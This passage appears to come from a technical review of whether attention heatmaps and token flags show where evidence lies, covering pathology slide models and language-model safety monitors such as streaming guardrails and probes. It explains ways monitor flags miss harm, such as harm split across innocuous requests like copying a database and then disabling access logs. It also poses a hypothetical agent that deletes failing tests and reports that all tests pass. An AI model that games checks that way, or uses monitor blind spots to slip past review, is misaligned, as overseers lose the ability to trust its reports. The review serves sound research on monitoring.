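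Softmax pooling worked better because it gives every step some weight. On solutions whose steps humans had checked, it found the first error more accurately than attention pooling and nearly as well as a model trained on labels for each step. Jia and colleagues also proved that with softmax pooling at a low enough temperature, the classifier that best fits unlimited training data labels every item correctly. The proof assumes that no harmless item appears only in positive bags. A word like "tonight" would violate that assumption if it appeared in attacks and never in ordinary chats.

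Jia and colleagues retrained the whole language model, which, unlike training a probe, could change what the activations at each step contained. Their solutions also had at most a few dozen steps, and they were unsure whether the method would work for bags with hundreds or thousands of items. A 6,000-token chat falls in that range.

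## What did audits of attention heatmaps in pathology find?

The audits found that attention heatmaps often fail to show which tissue led a model to its prediction. The maps did best when the task was to find a tumor, and worse when the label was something pathologists can't reliably see, such as a viral infection or a patient's chance of survival. The audits are useful for judging chat monitors because they use real data with thousands of patches per slide, and specialists had outlined the tumor on some of the slides.

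### How heatmaps became a check on the model

A digital slide can contain 10 billion pixels. Software cuts it into patches, and a patch encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers. The encoder is usually a large network already trained on pathology images, and developers often leave it unchanged, just as a probe's developers leave the language model unchanged. They then train a smaller model to pool the patches, using one label per slide. *xMIL* (Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues, 2024) used slides that had about 10,500 patches on average.

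Labels for single patches are scarce because a pathologist would have to outline the diseased tissue on every slide by hand. For some tasks, pathologists can't reliably tell which patches to outline, even when a laboratory test has shown, for example, that the tumor has a mutation in the TP53 gene.

An attention model already computes a weight for every patch, so coloring the slide by weight to make a heatmap takes almost no extra work. Researchers use these maps to check that a model relies on diseased tissue and to look for signs of disease that pathologists don't know yet. *Initialization matters in few-shot adaptation of vision-language models for histopathological image classification* (2026) follows the usual practice and compares the attention map of a lung cancer slide with a pathologist's outline of the tumor. This comparison tests whether the map locates the tumor. A map that does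 can still misrepresent what the model based its prediction on, so a reader who sees the overlap may wrongly conclude that the model recognized the cancer for the right reason.

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *DTFD-MIL*, objected early to treating a high weight as a sign of disease. They pointed to strong false positive regions in the attention maps of slides with no tumor. Such regions are hard to avoid when the weights must sum to one and the software scales the colors to each slide. Zhang and colleagues instead derived a score for each patch $k$ and class $c$:

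$$L_k^c = \sum_d \beta_d^c\, \big(K a_k h_{k,d}\big)$$

Here $K$ is the number of patches, $a_k$ is the weight of patch $k$, and $h_{k,d}$ is the $d$-th number in that patch's list. $\beta_d^c$ is the rate at which the slide's score for class $c$ changes with the quantity in parentheses, averaged over all patches. If the classifier after pooling is linear, $L_k^c$ equals weight times value, the same quantity as a token's contribution in an attention probe.

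### Removing patches in order

Hense and colleagues assumed that an evidence function scores each patch, replacing the assumption that every patch has a hidden label of 0 or 1. The score is positive if the patch supports the slide's label, negative if it counts against the label and zero if it is irrelevant. Scores further from zero mean stronger effects, and a patch's score can depend on the other patches in the slide.

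To estimate this function, they adapted layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's score and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its share of the score among the units that fed into it:

$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{q_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} q_{i'j}}\; r_j$$

Here $r_j$ is unit $j$'s share, and $q_{ij}$ is the amount that unit $i$ in the layer below contributed to unit $j$. The method treats attention weights as fixed numbers, so in a linear attention probe with no added constant, it gives each token its weight times its value. LRP is more useful for a transformer, in which patches exchange information before the model makes its prediction.

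They first tested the maps on three digit tasks, including the Four Bags and Adjacent Pairs tasks that Chraki and colleagues later used. In the third, a bag is positive if it contains more distinct digits from {4, 6, 8} than from {5, 7, 9}. The attention model had an AUROC of 0.97, but its attention map scored only 0.45 for finding the evidence on both sides, compared with 0.42 for random scores and 0.91 for LRP. An additive model like the one Javed and colleagues proposed was less accurate than the attention model, with an AUROC of 0.89. Javed and colleagues had found no such loss in their tests on tissue.

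For the real slides, Hense and colleagues removed patches in the order each map ranked them and tracked the prediction. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, so a lower number means the prediction fell sooner. "Single" ranks each patch by the model's prediction for that patch alone.

| Model and task | Random | Attention | Single | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pooling, tumor in lymph nodes | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
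| Attention pooling, type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| Attention pooling, HPV infection | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Attention pooling, TP53 mutation | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Transformer, tumor in lymph nodes | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Transformer, type of lung cancer | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Transformer, HPV infection | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Transformer, TP53 mutation | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

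With attention pooling, the attention map came close to the better methods only on tumor detection. It did little better than a random order with either model on human papillomavirus (HPV) infection in head and neck cancer. LRP had the best result in every row. Hense and colleagues developed this version of LRP themselves, and they included only slides that the model classified correctly.

They also examined a slide of an HPV-positive tumor that the transformer wrongly scored close to zero. (The paper's text calls the slide a false positive at one point, but the score and the figure indicate a missed infection.) LRP marked evidence for an infection at the edge of the tumor and stronger evidence against it inside. A pathologist who examined the edge found a high density of lymphocytes, immune cells that often accompany HPV. The LRP map therefore gave the pathologist a reason for the error.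 The attention map did not explain the negative prediction or separate the two regions.

Single, which scores each patch on its own, also failed on this slide. Every patch scored between 0.95 and 0.97, even though the whole slide scored close to zero. This can happen in a transformer because the patches change one another's representations, but not in a linear attention probe, whose score always lies between its lowest and highest values.

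### Sixty combinations of task and model

Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, extended the audit to ten datasets. Four were for the classification tasks from the earlier work. Two were for predicting a number, either the activity of the gene AURKA in breast cancer or a score for homologous recombination deficiency (HRD), a fault in DNA repair. The last four were for predicting patients' survival with breast, brain, kidney or colorectal cancer. On each dataset, they trained an attention model, a transformer and a Mamba model, which processes the patches as a sequence before pooling them with attention. They used two patch encoders, which gave 60 combinations of dataset, model and encoder.

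They compared random scores with six methods: attention, Single, LRP, integrated gradients, gradient times input and the squared gradient. To grade a map, they sorted the patches into 100 groups by rank and removed one group at a time. They did this once from the highest rank down and once from the lowest rank up. A faithful map should make the prediction fall quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The grade, called the symmetric relevance gain (SRG), is the area between the two curves:

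$$\text{SRG} = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{m=0}^{100}\Big[f\big(X_m^{\text{lowest first}}\big) - f\big(X_m^{\text{highest first}}\big)\Big]$$

$f(X_m)$ is the model's output after $m$ groups have been removed. The same calculation works on the three words from the office-network chat, where "quietly" had a weight of 0.70 and a value of 0.2, "credentials" had a weight of 0.25 and a value of 4.0, and "tonight" had a weight of 0.05 and a value of −1.0. With one word per group and an empty chat scored as zero, ranking the words by value gives an SRG of 2.03. Ranking them by weight gives −0.26, because removing "quietly" first raises the score.

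For every slide, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ranked the seven sets of scores from best to worst. Over all 60 combinations, the average rank was 1.8 for Single, 2.1 for LRP, 2.8 for integrated gradients, and between 4.4 and 5.9 for attention and the two simpler gradient methods. In a separate analysis of how large the differences were, those last three methods fell in the same group as random scores. Attention was more competitive on classification than on the other tasks. Single did best with attention pooling and Mamba, and LRP did best with transformers. LRP, the researchers' own earlier method, came second overall, which makes it less likely that they designed the comparison to favor it.

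In a linear attention probe, Single ranks tokens by value and LRP ranks them by contribution, so the results favor either ranking over a map of attention weights. They are weaker evidence for choosing values over contributions, because the test itself may favor values. Removing the token with the highest value can never raise the score, but removing the token with the highest contribution can raise it if that token's value is below the weighted average.

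Two example slides show two ways attention maps can mislead. On a breast cancer slide, the attention map highlighted much the same tissue as Single and LRP, but didn't distinguish tissue that pointed to a high HRD score from tissue that pointed to a low one. On a kidney cancer slide, it highlighted considerably different tissue from those two methods.

A heatmap can accurately show which tissue a model relies on even when it is the wrong tissue, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also compared heatmaps with direct measurements of gene activity. These came from spatial transcriptomics, which records how active each gene is at many spots on a slide. They divided four breast cancer slides into blocks of up to 100 patches and trained a transformer to predict a gene's total activity in each block. The model never received the measurements for single patches. On a slide left out of training, they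 checked whether the heatmap's patch scores rose and fell with those measurements.

For the gene FASN, scores from Single, LRP and integrated gradients correlated with the measurements at 0.54 to 0.78 on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, the correlations were 0.15 to 0.64. Attention maps consistently had lower correlations for both genes. The test covered only four slides and two genes, which the researchers chose partly because a model could predict them well. But it measured localization without relying on anyone's opinion of where the evidence should be.

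Removing patches also avoids a common problem with deletion tests on images, where researchers have to fill the hole with something. A slide model accepts any number of patches, so Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues argue that removal doesn't produce unnatural inputs. But a slide with 1% of its patches left is still unlike anything in the training data. Other choices in the test can also affect the ranking. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that the ranking of explanation methods for breast MRI scans depended strongly on how the researchers replaced the removed regions and measured the change, though the study covered only one task and one type of model.

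These maps all give one number per patch, so they can't show how the model combines evidence from different regions. *Symb-xMIL* (Luo, Hense and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by measuring how closely a model's behavior matches decision rules that people can read.

### Adding and removing chosen tissue

A researcher can also choose which tissue to remove instead of following a map's ranking. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Kim and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method for this called HIPPO, which removes chosen patches from a slide, or adds patches from another slide, and measures the change in the prediction. Tissue is necessary if the prediction fails without it, and sufficient if it produces the prediction without the rest of the slide.

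The researchers applied HIPPO to CAMELYON16, the lymph-node dataset from the other audits, in which pathologists had outlined the metastases. They trained attention models with six patch encoders. The best model used the UNI encoder and classified all 129 test slides correctly. But when they removed every tumor patch from the 49 positive slides, this model still called 27% of them positive. It did so for 41% of the slides that had contained large metastases, compared with 23% for the model using the REMEDIS encoder. The models using the other four encoders still called between 8% and 14% of all 49 slides positive.

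Also removing the tissue within about a millimeter of the tumor reduced the UNI model's share from 27% to 12%. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned how a metastasis changes the tissue around it, or that it may distinguish healthy from diseased tissue less reliably. On these slides, a heatmap that shaded only the tumor would leave out tissue that was enough for a positive prediction, even though it would look ideal to a pathologist.

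The UNI model detected 98% of the positive slides when only the tumor remained. But when the researchers inserted one tumor patch, 128 micrometers wide, into each of 80 healthy slides, the model missed the tumor in 41% of them. Three models with lower accuracy on the original slides missed none. A developer who chose a model by its accuracy on the original slides would have picked one that often missed this patch.

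The mismatch between a patch's attention weight and its effect on the prediction was clearest in models that predicted survival. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues took slides with a high predicted risk and removed the 1% of patches with the highest attention weights. In 45% of the melanoma slides and 40% of the breast cancer slides, those patches had been lowering the predicted risk. A doctor who read the heatmaps for those slides as showing dangerous tissue would have had it backward. The models were weak, with concordance indices of 0.557 for melanoma and 0.667 for breast cancer, where 0.5 is chance. That limits what we can learn from them about cancer, but we can still test whether a heatmap reflects how a model made its prediction.

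Two heatmaps can also look almost the same even though removing the patches they highlight has very different effects. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues studied 38 brain tumor slides on which a model had missed an IDH mutation. Removing the 20% of patches with the highest attention weights corrected 16% of these errors, while removing the 20% that HIPPO's search selected corrected 76%. Yet the two sets shared a median of 70% of their patches. On one slide they shared 89%, but removing the high-attention patches raised the predicted probability of a mutation only from 0.24 to 0.30, while removing HIPPO's set raised it to 0.93.

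HIPPO's large advantage is unsurprising, because its search selects patches by their effect on the prediction. The same search might also raise predictions above the threshold on slides without a mutation, so the 76% doesn't prove that the removed tissue caused the error. The 16% for attention doesn't have this problem, and it shows that the most heavily weighted patches rarely caused the error.

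### Did heatmaps expose confounders?

Pathology models can learn a confounder, such as a difference in staining between hospitals, instead of the disease. To test whether a heatmap would show this, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a blue square, similar to a pathologist's pen mark, to every slide without a tumor. They then trained a new model, which classified the test slides perfectly.

On slides with cancer, the attention map highlighted the metastases, as a sound model's map should. But removing this tissue didn't change the predictions. The model classified these slides as positive because they had no blue square, much as the classifiers in Raff and Holt's tests relied on the absence of poison.

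If the patches on a slide without a blue square all had similar values, the attention weights hardly affected the output, and the metastases could have received high weights just because they look different from the surrounding tissue. HIPPO's search gave a better warning. On one positive slide, no patch had an effect larger than 0.02, and the effects were spread evenly over the tissue. In a model trained without the squares, the largest effect was 0.09, and the patches with large effects were inside the tumor.

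A real difference in staining would be even harder to find on a map, because it can tint the whole slide, leaving no region to highlight. Other confounders can be in the same place as the real evidence. Rai (2026), in *CPathOGen*, points out that knowing where a model focuses doesn't show which feature of the tissue influenced it. A highlighted tumor could have affected the score through the shape of its cells, their density or the color of the stain.

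Dawood, Branson, Tejpar and colleagues documented such confounding in 2026, in models that predict molecular markers from slides. Oncology News' *Are AI pathology tools seeing real biology — or hidden bias?* describes how these models can rely on correlations between markers, and how their accuracy often declined when the correlations were absent. A heatmap would be a poor way to detect this, since the same tumor can show signs of several markers. Comparing accuracy between groups of patients is more direct. Dawood and colleagues concluded that the models can't yet replace molecular tests, but might help decide which patients to test.

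A more faithful heatmap, made with LRP, helped uncover a possible confounder in the HPV task. For each infected slide, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues took the 10% of patches that LRP scored highest, measured the mix of cell types in them and grouped the slides by the results. In one group, these patches had many immune cells inside the tumor, a known sign of HPV. In another, they had many immune cells outside the tumor, and every slide came from a tonsil. Tumors with HPV often grow there, so the model may have learned to recognize the tonsil instead of the infection. The researchers needed the cell counts and the origin of each sample, as well as the heatmap, to notice this.

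A third group included five HPV-positive slides on which a pathologist found no typical signs of the virus. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest that the model may have detected signs the pathologist didn't recognize. The heatmap doesn't rule out that the model detected another confounder instead.

### Where attention does follow the tumor

Attention maps have a better record on CAMELYON16, partly because a metastasis can occupy a tiny part of a slide. Averaging over all patches hides a tumor that small, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests, mean pooling had an AUROC of 0.528 on this dataset, close to guessing. An attention model has to learn weights that favor useful patches to do well there. This fits Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention is worth testing as an explanation only when a model needs it. In Haab and colleagues' artificial bags, by contrast, about half the items were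 important, and equal weights would have been enough.

Attention on the wrong tissue can also be useful, because it can suggest the cause of an error. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues found that one of their models missed a metastasis on a slide where its highest attention weights were on fat. When they removed the fat, the model detected the cancer and its attention moved to the tumor, which confirmed that the fat had caused the miss. Adding the same fat to 48 other positive slides caused between one and five new misses in each of the five models they reported.

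In a study of breast cancer recurrence, attention mostly agreed with the effects of removing parts of the image. Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, trained attention models with 14 encoders to predict a score, normally computed from gene activity, for the risk that the cancer would return. When the models predicted a high risk, their attention was usually concentrated on the tumor, but on some slides it was spread out.

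The researchers then used HIPPO to test the tumor's role. Removing the tumor significantly lowered the high-risk score in every model. Leaving only the tumor caused no significant change in seven models and raised the score in nearly all the others. The researchers concluded that the tumor was necessary for high-risk predictions and, in most models, sufficient. "Necessary" is a strong word for some of these results, because the standardized drop ranged from 1.77 down to a very small 0.12. The test also identifies what drives the model's prediction, which may differ from what makes a cancer return.

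Developers can also train a model so that its attention weights more closely match each patch's effect on the output. *Counterfactual Intervention in Attention Multiple Instance Learning for Digital Pathology* (Chraki et al., 2026) reports that removing the most heavily weighted patches lowered confidence more in a model trained this way than in a standard attention model. The paper describes this experiment as qualitative.

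*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, August 2026) presents recommendations from a special interest group on computational pathology, based on more than 100 studies. The group still recommends attention maps as a quick check of where a model focuses, but treats them as evidence of correlation. Before claiming that a region drives a prediction, it says, researchers should alter the region in a realistic way, such as filling it with neighboring tissue, and measure the effect. The group also wants researchers to check whether explanations stay consistent between hospitals, scanners and stains, which few studies have done.

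They advise reporting at least one gradient-based method and one method that alters the input, and describing where the two disagree. They think agreement strengthens the evidence, and they recommend a pathologist's review when the methods disagree. However, agreement is better evidence of faithfulness than of localization, because two faithful methods should both highlight a shortcut if the model relies on one.

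Experts still disagree about how much of this a developer should have to do. Innani and colleagues cite a panel of 37 experts that considered performance and generalizability essential for AI-based markers but explanations only advisable. Innani and colleagues themselves would ask for more evidence where mistakes are more dangerous. They think a heatmap may be enough for a tool that sorts slides before a pathologist examines them, but for high-risk uses they would require several explanation methods and tests at more than one site.

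## Do flagged tokens sit where the harm is in the text?

Flagged tokens tend to be closer to the harm than randomly chosen tokens would be, but they often miss it. One cause is that a language model passes information between tokens, so evidence of harm can appear at a harmless word. Another is that people often disagree about which words are harmful.

### What a token's activation contains

In a standard attention model for pathology, the encoder processes each patch separately, so a flag on a patch at least concerns the tissue in that patch. In a language model, the activation at a token can also carry information from earlier tokens, so a flag on a full stop may reflect the sentence before it.

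Suppose a user tells the office chatbot, "Copy the payroll database to my home server. The owner must not find out." Another user writes, "Copy the payroll database to my home server. The owner approved it today." Models such as Llama pass information only forward, so the tokens of the identical request have the same activations in both chats, as long as the text before them is also the same. A probe therefore computes the same values for "payroll" and "server" in both chats. Its values can differ only in the second sentence, where the most informative token may be the final full stop, because the whole message precedes it. A reviewer marking the harm would probably choose the request to copy.

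Suppose the first user reverses the order of the two sentences. Every token of the request then comes after the words about the owner, so the flag could move to "payroll" even though the words and the harm are the same.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, give a simplified formula for one step of this mixing. They score each token for a concept, such as joy, in the same way that a probe computes a value. An attention head that specializes in the concept then changes token $i$'s score from $s_i$ to

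$$s_i' = s_i + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, s_j$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that token $i$ gives to token $j$, and $\lambda$ is the head's strength. In a model such as Llama, $j$ covers only token $i$ and the tokens before it. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and a full stop has a score of 0. If the full stop gives 80% of its attention to a word with a score of 4 and the rest to words with a score of 0, its new score is 3.2. A real model has many heads in each of its dozens of layers, so evidence can end up far from the word it came from.

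Researchers can partly trace the evidence back. Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, trained probes to identify how two entities are related, for example that a bridge crosses a river. The probes use only the position just before the model writes the second entity. Popovič and Färber split the output of each attention head $h$ at that position, $t$, into one part for each source token $j$:

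$$\Delta_h(t) = \sum_j W_h\big(A_h(t,j)\, V_h(j)\big)$$

$A_h(t,j)$ is the head's attention weight on token $j$, $V_h(j)$ is the information the head takes from that token, and $W_h$ is a learned matrix. The probe is linear, so its score splits in the same way. In one example, the high-scoring tokens included "crosses" and "Bridge", although the probe's only input came from a later position.

The relevant information came from more than one token. With the heads' full output, the probes chose the right relation out of five 90% to 91% of the time. When Popovič and Färber kept only the part that came from the last token of the first entity, accuracy fell to about 65%. A high score on "Bridge" could also partly reflect the words before it, because $V_h(j)$ already contains information that earlier layers moved to token $j$ from elsewhere.

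### Summary tokens and sinks

Some tokens carry a summary of the text before them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety monitors from Alibaba, including one that checks text as it streams. This version classifies a user's whole message from the activation at the marker that ends the message. Although the marker has no content of its own, the monitor's average F1 on seven sets of English prompts was within two points of a version that writes out its verdict. Training aimed at that marker may account for some of this, but probes on unmodified models give similar evidence, since last-token probes had the best average in the compliance audit.

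A token can also summarize a smaller unit of text, such as a name. Popovič and Färber cite several studies in which a model gathered information about an entity at the last token of the entity's name. In "Bank of England", that token would be "England". A flag on "England" might therefore concern the bank, but a reader who saw only that word shaded would probably think of the country.

An attention sink is a token that receives much of a language model's attention regardless of its content. The most common example is the first token, which in many models is a marker for the start of the text. Nothing comes before that marker, so its activation is the same in every chat and, unlike a summary, can't carry information about the user's request.

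An attention probe can still give this marker a high weight. Let $E$ be the marker's term in the softmax, $\exp(q \cdot x)$, and $c$ its value. Both are constant, and the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{E\,c + \sum_j e_j v_j}{E + \sum_j e_j}$$

where $e_j$ and $v_j$ are the softmax term and value of each other token. Suppose $E$ is 9 and $c$ is −2. In a harmless chat, the other terms might add up to 1, with an average value of 1. The marker then gets 90% of the weight and the score is −1.7. In a harmful chat, the other terms might add up to 81, with an average value of 3, which leaves the marker with 10% and gives a score of 2.5. The marker supplies a default score for chats in which nothing else stands out. A dark first token on the map of the harmless chat means only that no other token received much weight. Developers can avoid this by leaving such markers out of the pool.

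### What counts as the true location?

To judge whether a flag is in the wrong place, a researcher needs a reference for where the harm is. The most direct way to get one is to ask people to mark the harmful words. This works fairly well for insults but is harder for longer replies. The Qwen Team reports that annotators agreed poorly on individual tokens, so it asked them to mark only the first sentence where a reply became unsafe or controversial.

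Another definition treats the harmful words as those that someone has to remove to make the text harmless. Unlike the deletion test for faithfulness, which measures the monitor's score, this definition requires a person or another model to judge the harm. Often more than one deletion would work. In the request about the payroll database, removing either "payroll database" or "to my home server" might be enough. Deletion can also create harm, since removing "never" from "Never mix bleach with ammonia" turns a warning into an instruction.

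The Qwen Team used a third definition, based on rollouts, to make training labels for its streaming monitor. It starts with a reply already labeled unsafe or controversial and cuts it off after each token. Several language models then continue the text from that point, and another version of Qwen3Guard judges each completed reply. A token passes this step if

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} u_j \ge 0.85$$

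where $k$ is the number of continuations and $u_j$ is 1 if continuation $j$ is unsafe or controversial and 0 otherwise. With 20 continuations, at least 17 would have to be bad. The team chose 85% because it matched human labels well in pilot tests.

Rollouts alone can place the harm too early. After "Sure, here are the steps:", most continuations might be dangerous, even though the reply has not yet revealed anything. The team therefore also used a large language model to judge the unfinished text without guessing what would follow. The first token judged unsafe on both checks becomes the boundary, and every token after it gets the label of the whole reply. The method finds where the harm begins but not where it ends, so a polite closing sentence after the boundary counts as unsafe.

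The table shows what the three definitions would imply for different kinds of harmful reply.

| Harm in the reply | Human-marked words | Deletion | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful sentence | The sentence | Any part that the harm depends on | A token in the sentence |
| Two steps that are harmful only together | Both steps, or nothing | Either step | A token in the later step |
| The same harmful step twice | Both copies | Both copies | A token in the first copy |
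| A missing warning | Nothing | The advice that needed the warning | The point where a warning becomes unlikely |

When harm comes from a combination of individually harmless parts, such as a request to copy a database and a later one to switch off the access logs, it has no single location in the text. The activations in the later request can carry information about both requests, so a flag there would make sense. But a reviewer who read only the flagged sentence would see an ordinary request about logs and might dismiss the alarm.

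An omission is even harder to locate in the text. Suppose an AI agent truthfully reports that all its tests pass but leaves out that it deleted the ones that failed. A monitor might flag "pass" or the end of the message, and the alarm would be correct. But the evidence is in the record of the agent's actions, so no flagged words in the report could show a reviewer what went wrong.

None of these studies compares all three definitions on the same texts. The Qwen Team came closest by testing its streaming monitor, which had learned from rollout labels, against the sentences that people chose. In nearly 86% of 813 replies, the monitor's first flag was in the chosen sentence. In about 67% of 569 samples that also included a model's written reasoning, which is less structured, the monitor detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens.

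The 86% is encouraging, but the test was loose. A flag anywhere in a 30-word sentence counts as a hit, and the team had already removed the samples on which annotators disagreed. Replies that comply with a harmful request may also become unsafe early, so it would help to know how often a rule that always chose the first sentence would be right.

### How well do the flags match?

The clearest test of flags from a probe trained without token labels comes from research on steering, which changes a model's activations to alter its behavior. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) wanted to make replies less toxic without affecting harmless text, so they built a gate that controls the strength of the steering at each token. The gate is a linear classifier for each layer, trained on the average activations of 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences.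 They used averages because it is often unclear which tokens make a sentence toxic. This makes the gate a probe with mean pooling, and its map shows each token's score, converted to a value between 0 and 1.

They then applied the gate to 2,000 online comments from Toxic Spans, a collection in which people had marked the toxic passages. They averaged the gate's output over layers and counted a token as toxic if most of its characters were inside a marked passage.

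| Model | AUROC across all posts | AUROC within toxic posts | Average precision (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.40 (0.13) |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.47 (0.12) |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.45 (0.13) |

The ranking within toxic posts is the better measure of localization, because a gate could do well across all posts just by giving higher scores to every token in a toxic post. The two columns are almost the same, so the gate ranked the marked words above other words in toxic posts.

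An AUROC of 0.70 still leaves many errors on a single comment. In a 40-token comment with five toxic tokens, about ten of the 35 harmless tokens would, on average, rank above a toxic one. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues describe the localization as "preferential rather than exact". The same gates had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.88 for classifying whole comments, although on a different dataset.

The test also favored the gate, because the gate's training sentences and the Toxic Spans comments both involve profanity and insults, where the harm is often in single words. A list of swear words might have done well too, so comparing the gate with such a list would be more informative than comparing it with chance. The result may not hold for the payroll request, in which every word is ordinary.

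Another of their experiments suggests that flags can come before the harm. They trained a gate to detect text about bananas, as a harmless substitute for toxicity. Its output was especially high at tokens where the model could have written about bananas next, even though the steering prevented it. A language model's activations help predict the next word, so a flag may reflect what is likely to come as well as what came before.

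**Only the highest scores are reliable.** Goldberg and colleagues found that most tokens inside a marked passage get concept scores similar to those of background tokens. In a passage that people had marked as expressing joy, for example, a few tokens had extremely high scores, but many scored no higher than tokens in texts without joy. In a set of images, where the "tokens" are image patches, only about 40% of the patches showing a concept scored higher than 98% of the patches from images without it, even at the best layers.

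They then tried to detect whether a text or image contained a concept, using the highest score among its tokens. For most concepts, detection was best when the threshold let through only the top 5% to 10% of the tokens that people had marked for the concept. Lowering the threshold let through more of the marked tokens but also too many others. On three text collections, this method had F1 scores of 0.64, 0.70 and 0.45, compared with 0.51, 0.52 and 0.28 for the mean over all tokens.

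Goldberg and colleagues explain the pattern with their formula. If two tokens differ in score by $D$, a head that specializes in the concept changes the difference to

$$D' = (1 + \lambda\gamma V)\,D$$

where $\gamma$ measures how strongly the head's attention depends on the concept and $V$ is the average variance of the scores it attends to. All differences grow, but those among high-scoring tokens can grow fastest, which separates a few tokens from the rest. If this continued for long enough, attention would concentrate on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the top ones would fade. The proof uses a simplified model, but disabling heads of this kind in real models reduced the gap between the top tokens and the rest more than disabling random heads.

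A very high score is good evidence that the concept appears somewhere in the text, but a low score doesn't show that a token is unrelated to the concept. The result also doesn't show that the highest-scoring token is inside the passage that contains the concept. Goldberg and colleagues took their background tokens only from texts without the concept, because attention spreads the concept to neighboring tokens. That is reasonable for detection, but it means they didn't compare a harmful sentence with the sentence next to it.

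A separate test of localization used nine methods to map where a concept appears in a text. The usual approach finds the words that make the text's activations resemble a general description of the concept. On a collection of essays, these maps had F1 scores of only 0.25 to 0.40 against the passages people marked. Replacing the general description with the average activation of the text's own highest-scoring tokens matched or improved the result for every method.

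Popovič and Färber compared their token scores with how typical each word was of a relation, measured by how much the word stood out in five example texts for that relation relative to the examples for 15 other relations. The average rank correlation was only 0.095 to 0.115 in the four models they tested.

Nobody had marked the right words in these texts, so the weak correlation does not establish that localization failed. Popovič and Färber take it as evidence that the probes did not rely mainly on keywords. However, nearly half of the positive token scores fell on words typical of the predicted relation, and 5% to 8% of the probes' errors closely followed such words. Five examples also give only a rough idea of which words are typical, which would lower the correlation whatever the probes relied on.

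### Do token-level labels help?

Training a monitor on labels for individual tokens can make its flags much more precise, at least on texts like those in training. *Try training token-level probes* describes a small experiment with short answers to factual questions, such as the false answer "Located on the Seine River, the capital of France is London." The researcher had the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku label the false words in about 100 answers and trained a linear probe on the activations of a small Qwen model.

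On new answers of the same kind, the probe mostly highlighted the false words and nothing else, although it missed some city names. A probe trained on each text's average activation did much worse. Its highest-scoring token was the same in the true and the false version of an answer, so it couldn't have been the false word. The token-level probe also classified whole statements better, although it was trained on only 114 statements and the other on more than 600. But the two probes had different test sets, so this difference may be partly due to chance.

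The token-level probe did not transfer well to statements in another format. Its labels were also hard to produce, because Haiku marked no false words in about 30% of the false answers. Some false words also can't be recognized until later words appear. In "The human heart has two chambers", "two" is wrong only because "chambers" follows it, so a model that passes information only forward can't detect the error at "two".

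In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) used token labels to train a monitor that can stop a harmful reply before it is complete. To find the harmful tokens, they first compared how likely each token was under a safety-trained model and an uncensored one. They also asked a strong language model to identify them. Neither method gave reasonable labels, so they had a language model judge which sentences were harmful and labeled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful.

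When monitors trained only on complete replies judged unfinished ones, their average F1 for harmful and harmless replies fell to between 78.6 and 93.2, depending on the model. Monitors trained with labels for both tokens and replies scored 95.6 to 97.9, after processing an average of 18% of the tokens in a reply. Part of the gain may have come from practice judging unfinished replies, which even crude labels would provide.

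These figures measure whether the monitor stopped the right replies, not whether it flagged the right words. It stopped mostly at words related to verbs and nouns, which is what the labeling rule would teach it. Li and colleagues also describe a reply that condemns poaching, then continues, "However, for those who are determined", and gives a guide. The monitor attended to "However", which is a useful warning sign, but the harm is in the guide.

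Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained one model to classify prompts and mark the words that justify the decision. GPT-4o-mini supplied the word labels. To avoid leading it toward one answer, they prompted it to explain why each prompt was safe and why it was unsafe. They kept its word labels only if it rejected the false premise and accepted the true one.

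The table gives F1 scores for marking unsafe words. Each score is for the larger version of the model, tested on prompts from the same dataset as the training prompts. Islam and Surdeanu applied LIME and SHAP (which is based on Shapley values) to a classifier trained without word labels.

| Method | AEGIS2.0 | WildGuardMix | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 31.7 | 33.4 | 17.7 |
| SHAP | 45.9 | 39.9 | 21.5 |
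| Trained on word labels only | 69.5 | 70.4 | 45.5 |
| Trained on both kinds of label | 79.6 | 75.8 | 66.0 |

The models trained on word labels had an advantage because GPT-4o-mini produced both their training labels and the test labels. The LIME and SHAP explanations could be faithful despite their low scores, since the classifier they explained may have relied on words that GPT-4o-mini would not choose.

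Joint training usually kept its lead on other datasets. An exception was when models trained on ToxicChat marked words in WildGuardMix, where the joint model scored 38.1 and the model trained only on word labels scored 47.9. Word labels also helped the larger model classify whole prompts in all nine combinations of training and test data. Most of these gains were small, and the largest was from 61.2 to 70.0. Results for the smaller model were mixed.

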